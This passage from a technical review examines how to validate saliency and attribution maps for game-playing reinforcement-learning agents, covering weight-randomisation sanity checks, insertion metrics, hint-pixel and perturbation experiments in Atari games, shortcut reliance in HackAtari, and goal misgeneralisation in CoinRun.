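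A plausible attribution map matches what the reader expected, but that doesn't show it is accurate. If an agent relies on something the reader didn't expect, an accurate map will look wrong. Researchers therefore measure a method's accuracy on cases where they already know part of the answer, such as a network with random weights, a task the agent can solve only by using one particular object, or an agent trained with a planted cue.

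### Scrambling the network's weights

A network's weights store what it has learned, so a map that describes the network should change when someone replaces the weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They used Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

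Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation did not, even when every layer was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map. The researchers also computed the rank correlation between the old and new maps, which measures how similarly they order the pixels. It fell to zero almost immediately when the signs were kept, but stayed much higher when they were ignored.

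The outline can survive because integrated gradients gives 0 to every pixel that already has the baseline colour. If the baseline and Pong's background are both black, the map of any network, trained or random, is blank except at the objects. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. A tester should therefore compare ball 2's scores across networks instead of judging the maps by their overall look.

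Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels. Their networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that had learned nothing useful about zeros.

### Why a good method can fail, and a useless one can pass

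Trained and random networks can produce similar saliency maps because of the task itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so both maps could be correct.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore changed the task by deleting the bottom half of some digits and training a network to tell whole digits from halves. Here, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, although it had failed the original test. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. Their evidence consists mostly of example maps, so it shows that the test's result can change with the task but not how often it does.

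Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem, which is that pure noise gets an excellent score. The test often measures the similarity of maps $A$ and $B$ with an index called SSIM, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so the factor is close to 0 and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did well.

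Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should sometimes stay similar after the scrambling. Suppose the lower layers of a Pong network discard all information about ball 2. No change to the upper layers can recover it, so an accurate method must give ball 2 a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Under the test, this agreement counts against the method.

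These problems may explain why two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly when Binder and colleagues scrambled the network's weights. But when the researchers blurred parts of the image in order of attribution score, these methods predicted the network's response much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients did.

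Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so most of the gap remained. The other repair drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more disordered the scores become when the whole network is random:

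$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is higher when the scores are spread over many values. None of the ten attribution methods was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset.

The second repair cannot show which object the scores fall on, because a histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where those pixels are. If scrambling moved all the scores from ball 1 to an equally large ball 2, $q$ would be 0, the same as if the map had not changed.

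Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when the weights did, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because maps of random noise would also have changed. If a method fails the test, that is a reason to look for a fault in it, but the test can't show that any object's score is right.

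### Scrambled Atari agents and the insertion metric

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied these checks to agents. They trained a separate agent for each of four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders) and tested five methods on 1,000 states per game. Three were the blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, SARFA and RISE. The fourth covers one square patch of the frame at a time. The fifth, LIME, divides the frame into regions of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.

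Most of the methods passed the scrambling test, but the blurring maps changed little when the researchers scrambled the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. They traced this to the formula, which adds up the changes in every action's score. When they counted only the change in the chosen action's score, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. Covering the spots in black instead of blurring them made little difference.

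This fault matters less when testing whether an agent relies on an object than when explaining a single move, because an object can also affect behaviour through the scores of the other actions. Binder and colleagues' argument also applies here. If only the output layer is scrambled, the agent still detects the same objects, so the map should keep some of its structure.

Huber and colleagues then measured accuracy with the insertion metric, which uncovers the highest-scoring pixels first. They started with a frame of black or random pixels, uncovered 84 pixels at a time, and recorded after each step how the agent rated the action it had chosen in the original frame. With an accurate map, the rating should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. They used two ratings: the estimated return, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and the advantage, which measures how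 much better the action is than the situation's overall value.

| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 / −0.74 | 0.53 / −0.92 | 1.22 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.79 |
| Covering patches | 1.23 / −0.52 | 0.02 / −0.42 | 0.59 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.76 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 0.67 / −0.36 | 0.71 / −0.05 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.87 |
| RISE | 0.21 / −0.01 | 0.29 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.21 / 0.66 |
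| Blurring | 0.15 / −0.03 | 0.19 / −1.52 | 0.20 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.83 |
| Random map | 0.06 / −0.22 | 0.07 / −0.76 | 0.16 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.89 |

*Average insertion result for the advantage, starting from a black frame / from random pixels. Higher is better.*

When the starting frame was black, SARFA came first in three of the four games. When it was random pixels, a random map beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The researchers then switched SARFA from black to noisy replacements. Its results from random pixels rose to 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man and 0.73 in Frostbite, while its results from a black frame fell to about the level of a random map. Much of the ranking therefore depends on whether the method and the metric hide pixels in the same way.

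Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining which action an agent chooses, and covering patches or RISE for explaining how it values its situation. In the maps they inspected, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the score display, which is a good indicator of how the game is going but does not help the agent choose a move. A tester who used one of the other methods on this kind of agent might wrongly conclude that its moves depend on the display.

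Zuo and colleagues did not find this ranking on a different Ms. Pac-Man agent. They measured insertion by the probability of the chosen action and got 15.6% for SARFA, 45.7% for RISE and 62.8% for their own method, VisionMask. VisionMask had the best insertion result in all six of their environments and the best deletion result in all but Super Mario Bros. But the comparison favours VisionMask, because its training rewards masks that preserve the agent's action, which is close to what insertion measures. Huber and colleagues had also tuned their methods for their own metric, trying 4,918 combinations of settings.

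Insertion is also weak for testing whether an agent ignores an object, because it checks a map's high scores but not its zeros. In the Pong network $f = \max(b, e)$, suppose the ball and the opponent are both at height 2. A map that assigns all the attribution to the ball gets a perfect insertion result, since uncovering the ball alone brings $f$ to 2. But its zero for the opponent is wrong, because moving the opponent up raises $f$. Deletion would reveal the error here, since $f$ stays at 2 after the ball is removed.

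### Removing pixels and training again

Hiding pixels also produces frames unlike those in the network's training data, so its output may change because the frame is strange and not because information is missing. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain to avoid this problem, and *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes and applies it. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training image, trains new classifiers on what is left and measures their accuracy. If the highest-scoring pixels are the important ones, accuracy should drop sharply as the tester removes more of them, but many methods fail this test.

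However, the new networks can learn to use something else. Suppose a Pong network uses only the ball, and an accurate map shows this. If the tester erases the ball from all the training frames, a new network can learn to use the opponent's paddle, which is almost always level with the ball. The new network may then play about as well as the original, in which case the accurate map fails the test. Delfosse and colleagues saw the reverse when agents trained without the opponent in view still managed to play.

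Retraining therefore measures whether the task can be done without certain pixels, not whether a particular agent uses them. It also takes a lot of compute, because each method needs new training runs for each amount of removal, and agents take longer to train than most classifiers.

### Tasks that only one object can solve

Yona and Greenfeld's other experiments are closer to the two-ball problem because they use the same pictures for two tasks. Each picture showed a digit along with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, if any, and both were right 99% of the time. For both networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer. The researchers also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a certain group.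 The maps again highlighted the correct photograph, although this network was right only about 77% of the time.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) uses a similar design, with objects pasted onto photographs of scenes. One network learns to name the object and the other the scene, so a good attribution method should give the object a higher score in the first network.

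Using the same pictures for both networks controls for size, colour and position. An accuracy of 99% on digits shows that the network uses the digit, but the network may still respond slightly to the rectangle. If a map gives the rectangle a small score, we therefore can't tell from the accuracy whether that score is a mistake.

Proving that a network relies on a feature is easier. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) changed the labels of images so that the original content no longer predicted them well, then added a feature that did. Suppose, for example, that coin flips decide the labels and a watermark appears on every picture labelled 1. Without the watermark, a network's expected accuracy on new pictures would be 50%, so a network that reaches 95% must be using it.

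To be sure that an agent ignores an object, a tester can remove the object from the agent's input. If a program erases ball 2 from every frame before the frame reaches the network, the program and network together must ignore ball 2. Any score that a method gives to ball 2 in the original frame is an error, such as one caused by a blurred spot that covers both balls. This is a useful minimum check, but it is easy for methods that hide objects, because hiding ball 2 doesn't change the network's input.

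### The hint-pixel experiment

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* planted a cue for agents in three Atari games by adding a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels showed which action a strong expert agent, already trained on that game, would choose.

New agents then learned to imitate the expert. One group received true hints, so they could copy the answer from the top of the screen without looking at the game. The researchers called these agents overfit. A control group received hints with random values and had to use the game. Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at least as well as people. The researchers could not distinguish the two groups by watching them play.

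The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* presents this as a validation of its blurring method. The design is good because both groups saw hint pixels of the same size in the same place, so neither size nor position can explain the difference between the maps.

The researchers also tested whether other people could read the maps. They showed 31 students videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Each time, they asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

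| Answer | Video only | Video with map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered the robustness question correctly rose from 11 to 18 out of 31. They did somewhat better when asked what the overfit agent mainly used: 67.7% named the ball before seeing the map, and 67.7% named the hint pixels after seeing it. Some therefore noticed the hints without concluding that the agent was less robust. The other 13 students gave a wrong answer or none about robustness, even though one of the two maps highlighted a row of dots that has no part in the game.

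The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about other agents:

- The researchers inferred reliance from the training and did not report changing the hints afterwards to confirm it.
- The hints gave the right answer in every frame, so the agents probably relied on them heavily. The result does not show whether the method can detect weak reliance.
- The hints stayed in one place, away from the other objects, which makes them easy to blur separately. A second ball moves around and sometimes passes close to the first.
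- The agents learned by imitation. An agent trained by reward might use a cue only in some situations, and the tester would have to find those situations.
- Every student saw the videos without maps first. Some of the improvement could come from watching the same agents a second time, and a group that watched twice without maps would have shown how much.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the user does not know what the cue might be. They trained image classifiers that verifiably relied on cues the researchers had planted, then tested three families of explanation, including attribution. The explanations were ineffective at revealing an unknown cue, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated reliance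 on a cue in models that did not use it.

The two results are compatible. The hint pixels were visible and confined to one spot, so a map could highlight them, whereas a blur covers the whole background and leaves no particular spot to highlight. The unsuspected cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered, the padding around aeroplane pictures, was also in a fixed place. A tester who already suspects ball 2 is in a better position than one searching for any fault, but false alarms are a problem for both.

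### What people can do with the maps

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine situations from three games, each with the agent's action and a VisionMask map, and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. Over 89% found them helpful. This result measures people's impressions, because the participants did not have to predict an action or identify a faulty agent. They might also have found an edge detector helpful if it outlined Mario and his enemies. Huber and colleagues also warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing the maps look.

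Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used a stricter design in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They divided 124 people into four groups and scored how well each person could describe how an agent worked in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that broke down the agent's predicted rewards, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the control group. The study tested general understanding, and spotting a single irrelevant object could be easier or harder.

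A user study therefore needs questions with right answers, as in the hint-pixel experiment, and a group that sees no maps. A group that sees maps from a random network would also help. If those maps raise people's confidence as much as the real ones do, the confidence does not come from information about the agent.

### Validating a method on one's own agent

A tester can combine the best parts of these designs. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a Pong agent ignores ball 2, and how far to trust an attribution method's answer.

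1. Train two groups of agents with the same network, algorithm and amount of training. In the cue group, ball 2 always moves level with ball 1, so its height is a reliable guide. In the control group, ball 2 looks the same but moves independently. Making ball 1 flicker in both groups should encourage the cue group to use ball 2.
2. Move ball 2 alone in the finished agents, and record how much their action probabilities change. Sort the agents by this result instead of by their training, since some agents in the cue group may ignore ball 2 and some in the control group may rely on it.
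3. Use some of the agents to choose the method's settings and the score above which ball 2 counts as detected. Then fix both and test the method on the remaining agents, using the same frames for all of them. Include frames in which the balls are far apart.
4. If people will read the maps, give them the maps without saying which group an agent came from. Ask some of them about ball 2 by name, and ask others only whether anything is wrong.
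5. Report the detection rate, which is the share of relying agents that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ignoring agents that it flags.

For example, suppose that the method flags 16 of 20 relying agents and 3 of 20 ignoring agents. The detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 15%. If the tester thought beforehand that 30% of agents like this one rely on ball 2, a clear map lowers that probability to

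$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.85} \approx 9\%,$$

and a flag raises it to about 70%. Neither result settles the question, but the tester can now say how much the map is worth.

The number of agents limits how precise these rates can be. Even if the method raised no false alarms for 20 agents that ignore the object, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Testing 1,000 more frames from the same agents would not help much, because frames from one agent share its quirks.

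The rates also depend on how strongly the agents rely on the cue. A method might detect every agent that follows ball 2 closely but miss most of the agents that ball 2 affects only slightly. The tester can train more groups in which ball 2 is level with ball 1 in only 90%, 70% or 50% of rallies, and report the detection rate for each size of effect measured in step 2. If the method seldom detects effects below a certain size, a clear map is little evidence that the agent has no dependence weaker than that.

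## Experiments that change the object and watch the agent

In a simulated game, a tester can check whether a policy ignores an object by moving the object and running the agent again. This perturbation test needs no attribution method.

### One change, with everything else held fixed

A simulator can save its complete state and load it again later, so an agent can face the same moment of a game twice. To test whether a Pong agent ignores ball 2, a tester would:

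1. Stop the game and save the state $(x, o)$, along with the random seed that determines all the chance events still to come.
2. Load a copy and move ball 2 to a new position $o'$, changing nothing else.
3. Give the agent both versions and record its action probabilities for each.
4. Let the agent play on from both versions with the same seed, and record its actions and return.
5. Repeat this from many saved moments and with many positions of ball 2.

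A simple measure of the change in step 3 is the total variation distance:

$$D(x,o,o') = \tfrac12 \sum_a \big|\pi(a|x,o) - \pi(a|x,o')\big|.$$

If moving ball 2 changes the probabilities of up, stay and down from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, then $D = 0.15$. If the policy ignores ball 2, $D$ is 0 for every pair of positions.

Using the same seed makes differences in return easier to detect. Suppose returns have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two versions have a correlation of $\rho$. The difference between their returns then has a variance of

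$$2\sigma^2(1 - \rho).$$

If the results of the two games have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is a tenth of what it would be for two unrelated games. This advantage shrinks once the agent acts differently in the two versions, because the results then become less correlated.

A tester should also run a copy with no change and confirm that it plays out exactly like the original. If it doesn't, something other than the edit is varying. If the agent sees four frames at once, ball 2 must follow a consistent path through all four, or it will seem to jump. The edit can also fail. Pong stores the opponent's height in two memory cells, and according to *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), the game overwrites any change to one of them at the next step. A tester who edited only that cell might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the opponent.

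### Three kinds of change

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish three kinds of change by what they alter besides the pixels:

| Kind of change | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Different | Same | Mirroring the screen across a line of symmetry |
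| "Fat-hand" | Different | Different | Moving the player's character somewhere else |

The blurring and masking behind most saliency maps are distortions, so they can produce pictures that the game could never draw.

A fat-hand change is one that affects more than the tester intended. Whether a change counts as fat-handed depends on the question being tested. Moving ball 2 doesn't affect ball 1, so it suits a test of whether the agent relies on ball 2. Moving the opponent's paddle doesn't affect the ball's path, but it changes which shots will win, so the agent may aim differently. That could confuse the result of a test of whether the agent uses the paddle to locate the ball.

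### Few published claims had been tested

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support.

The researchers tested one of the three claims by running more games. They suspected that an agent playing Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface for air, had not learned to surface, and they found that it died mostly of suffocation. The other two claims came from a study by Annasamy and Sycara, who changed the games. They put an extra pellet next to a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to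 clear them. Both results fit the suspicion that the agents were repeating memorised moves.

Eight of the untested claims came from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, including the claim that its Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent. Some claims were too vague to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

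Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim in three parts: which objects the saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and how it should behave as a result. A tester can then change the objects and see whether the agent behaves as predicted.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

The researchers tested three such claims with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let a tester set any part of the game's state. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. They made saliency maps with gradients, blurring and object masking, and scored each object by the average saliency in a box around it.

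The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore it, so the highlight depended heavily on the tunnel's position. This undermines the explanation based on the map, but the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in some positions.

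The second claim concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player's own character. The game is deterministic, so an agent could learn which move goes with which score, much as it might learn to jump when a clock reads 40. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
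- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The experiment used 50 samples, each followed for 1,000 steps. All four changes altered the agent's accumulated reward, usually because the agent died early, and the two that made the displayed score jump around clearly harmed its play. If the displayed score has no effect on the rest of the game, this is strong evidence that the agent relied on it.

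The saliency of the score, however, stayed close to its original pattern under all four changes. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but their detailed results give p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. These p-values are probably too small, because they are consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, and successive moments of a game are not independent. The correlations are weak anyway, with the strongest accounting for less than 8% of the variation. The saliency map correctly highlighted the score, but it did not show which changes to the score would lower the reward.

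The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. It was based on enemies seeming more salient when they were close. The researchers first measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away. With object masking, moving an enemy had almost no effect on its saliency (correlations between −0.06 and 0.04).

With blurring, all five enemies tended to be more salient when close during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship remained significant for only one, and it was weak. Most of the pattern may therefore have been caused by something else that varies with distance in ordinary play. As with the tunnel, the experiment measured only saliency, so the agent may still have been avoiding nearby enemies.

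Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. The Amidar score fits this conclusion because the researchers used the map to find an object they might not have suspected, then showed that it mattered by changing it.

### Hiding Pong's opponent

Delfosse and colleagues, whose readable Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle, measured how closely that paddle follows the ball. They ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every 10 frames. The two heights had a Pearson correlation of 99.6%.

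Ordinary agents that learned from pixels had the same fault, and their importance maps did not reveal it. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays well. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, these agents also fell to the level of random play. The agents may have used all three objects to some degree, so the maps were not necessarily wrong. However, a map that highlights both the ball and the opponent cannot show that the agent is using the opponent to find the ball.

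The agents might have failed with the opponent hidden simply because they had never seen Pong without one. A second version of the game mostly avoids this problem. The opponent moves normally until it returns the ball, then stands still until the agent has hit the ball back. The opponent is always visible, at a height where it could have been in the ordinary game.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents from six training algorithms on this version. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the scores run from −21 to 21:

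| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after its shot |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Stopping the opponent is a slightly imprecise intervention because it also makes the opponent easier to beat. That side effect should have raised the agents' scores, so it cannot explain why five of the six scores collapsed.

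As a further control in the *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents on the changed game. These agents scored 18.1 points, while agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on the ordinary game, so the changed game was no harder to learn. The agents trained on ordinary Pong scored −12.6 on the changed game. People played both versions poorly, but the change did not make them worse. They scored −13.7 on the ordinary game and −12.2 on the changed one.

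The objection still partly holds, because a still opponent alongside a moving ball is rare in training, and an agent might respond badly to any rare combination. But every test that separates two closely linked objects has to use rare combinations. The tester can get better evidence by predicting the specific mistake that following the opponent would cause. The agent's paddle should stay near the height where the opponent stopped, and it should miss steep shots by roughly the vertical distance the ball has travelled. A general difficulty with rare combinations would not explain this pattern.

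IMPALA's small drop, from 9 to 6, is within the uncertainty of the measurements. Its agents evidently did not depend on the opponent's movement as the others did, even though they trained on the same game. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's network and its way of collecting experience could both help its agents adapt. These explanations are hard to separate because they describe the PPO agents' network in conflicting ways, and in one description it has the same style of image-processing layers as IMPALA's.

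### Removing the opponent from the agent's input

The readable agents built by Delfosse and colleagues choose an action in stages. First, a program lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas then compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the same numbers. The researchers noticed the fault in Pong from the tree's questions.

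This design also allows a remedy called concept pruning. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects, which removed every relation that involved it, and trained new agents. Those agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent, so removing it did not lower their average score. They could also play when the opponent was invisible, which is unsurprising because hiding it changes nothing in their input.

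Pruning makes it unnecessary to test whether the agent relies on the opponent, because the agent receives no information about the opponent's position except through the ball. But the tester must already know which object to remove, and the agent must take a list of objects as its input. In these experiments, the list came from the game's memory and had almost no errors. If another object had also moved with the ball, the new agents could have learned to follow that object.

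Another remedy was to leave the opponent in view and add a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues report that these agents did not rely on the opponent either. This approach lets the agent use the opponent for aiming, but it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid relying on the opponent in the original way, so the agent would still need a perturbation test.

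### Simplified Atari games

*HackAtari* changes games by overwriting their memory while they run. The 2024 version had 50 variations of 16 games, and Blüml and colleagues expanded it to more than 224 variations of 33 games. They used it to test whether the fault in Pong was isolated.

An agent may do worse on a changed game because the new game is harder. The researchers therefore chose mostly simplifications, meaning changes that people should handle at least as well as the original. They tested agents on 17 games, with up to four variations of each and 30 episodes per version. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and got no practice on the changed ones.

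For comparison, the researchers recruited about 130 people online (the paper gives both 128 and 134) and assigned each to one of 15 games. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

To compare games with different scoring systems, the study measures performance change relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|},$$

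where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is a random player's score on the same version. In Pong, random play scores about −20.7 on the original and −20.1 with the stopping opponent. PPO's lead over random play shrinks from 38.7 points to 5.1, a change of −87%. IMPALA's change is −12%.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA, the best of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. The decision-tree agents of Delfosse and colleagues lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15.

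These results cover many kinds of change, and only some bear on whether an agent ignores an irrelevant object or property. Changes of colour are the most relevant, along with very small changes of position:

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
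| Freeway: all cars are black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

*Scores on the original game and on the changed one.*

Changing the boxer's colour, which has no effect on the rules, made nearly perfect agents lose by a small margin. Recoloured bricks harmed the agents in Beylier and colleagues' experiment, but red bricks did not harm the DQN agents, so a result for one colour and one set of agents may not hold for others. Removing the mountains from the shooting game Star Gunner reduced i-DQN's score from 55,411 to 9,726 but had no such effect on IMPALA. If the mountains are only scenery, the i-DQN agents were relying on an irrelevant object.

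A colour change can be fat-handed too. The PPO agents saw the games in greyscale. A red ball that people can easily see in colour might be nearly as dark as the background in greyscale, and the agent would then fail because it couldn't see the ball. A tester should look at the changed frames as the agent receives them before drawing conclusions.

Other variations remove things that matter. The *HackAtari* study from 2024 shows how to recognise these, because it also trained PPO agents on each changed game:

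| Change | Original game | Changed game | Changed game, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Boxing: player can punch with one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

*Average PPO scores. The first two columns are for agents trained on the original game.*

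Agents trained on Kangaroo without enemies scored 0, as did agents trained on the original game and then tested without enemies. The original agents earn most of their points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes the reward they know how to get. Their fall to 0 is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut, although the changed game is much easier for people. In Freeway, agents trained with single-coloured cars did as well as agents on the ordinary game, so the original agents' drop in score with single-coloured cars does reflect what they had learned.

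Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The colour changes and the Pong result support this, but an agent that fails in a new maze may only have failed to learn about mazes in general. The comparison with people is also limited, because people always played the changed game last and could have improved partly through practice. They also brought a lifetime of experience with objects and games. Their scores show that most of the changed games were not harder for people, but not that an agent without shortcuts would have coped.

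### Coins that an agent touches by chance

Counting how often an agent touches an object can also mislead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but no longer pursued what had earned them reward.

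Here the object is relevant and the fault is ignoring it, but measuring this raises the same difficulty as measuring whether an agent ignores ball 2. A CoinRun agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch a coin that happens to be in its way. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often the agent would have captured an invisible coin. The effect of seeing the coin is the difference between the two rates:

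$$\text{effect} = P(\text{capture} \mid \text{coin visible}) - P(\text{capture} \mid \text{coin invisible}).$$

Suppose an agent captures the coin on 60% of levels. If it would capture an invisible coin on 58%, seeing the coin makes little difference. If it would capture an invisible coin on only 30%, seeing the coin doubles its chances.

The control showed that the agents did not ignore the coin completely, although the way they ran past it might have suggested that they did. Even agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation reduced the misses further.

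Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test a year later in *CoinRun*, using 50,000 new levels. They compared the standard agent with a simple script that always moves right and sometimes jumps. They also tested their own method, ACE, which works out two possible goals from unrewarded play in the new levels. One version of ACE pursues both goals, and the other asks a person which is correct.

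| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

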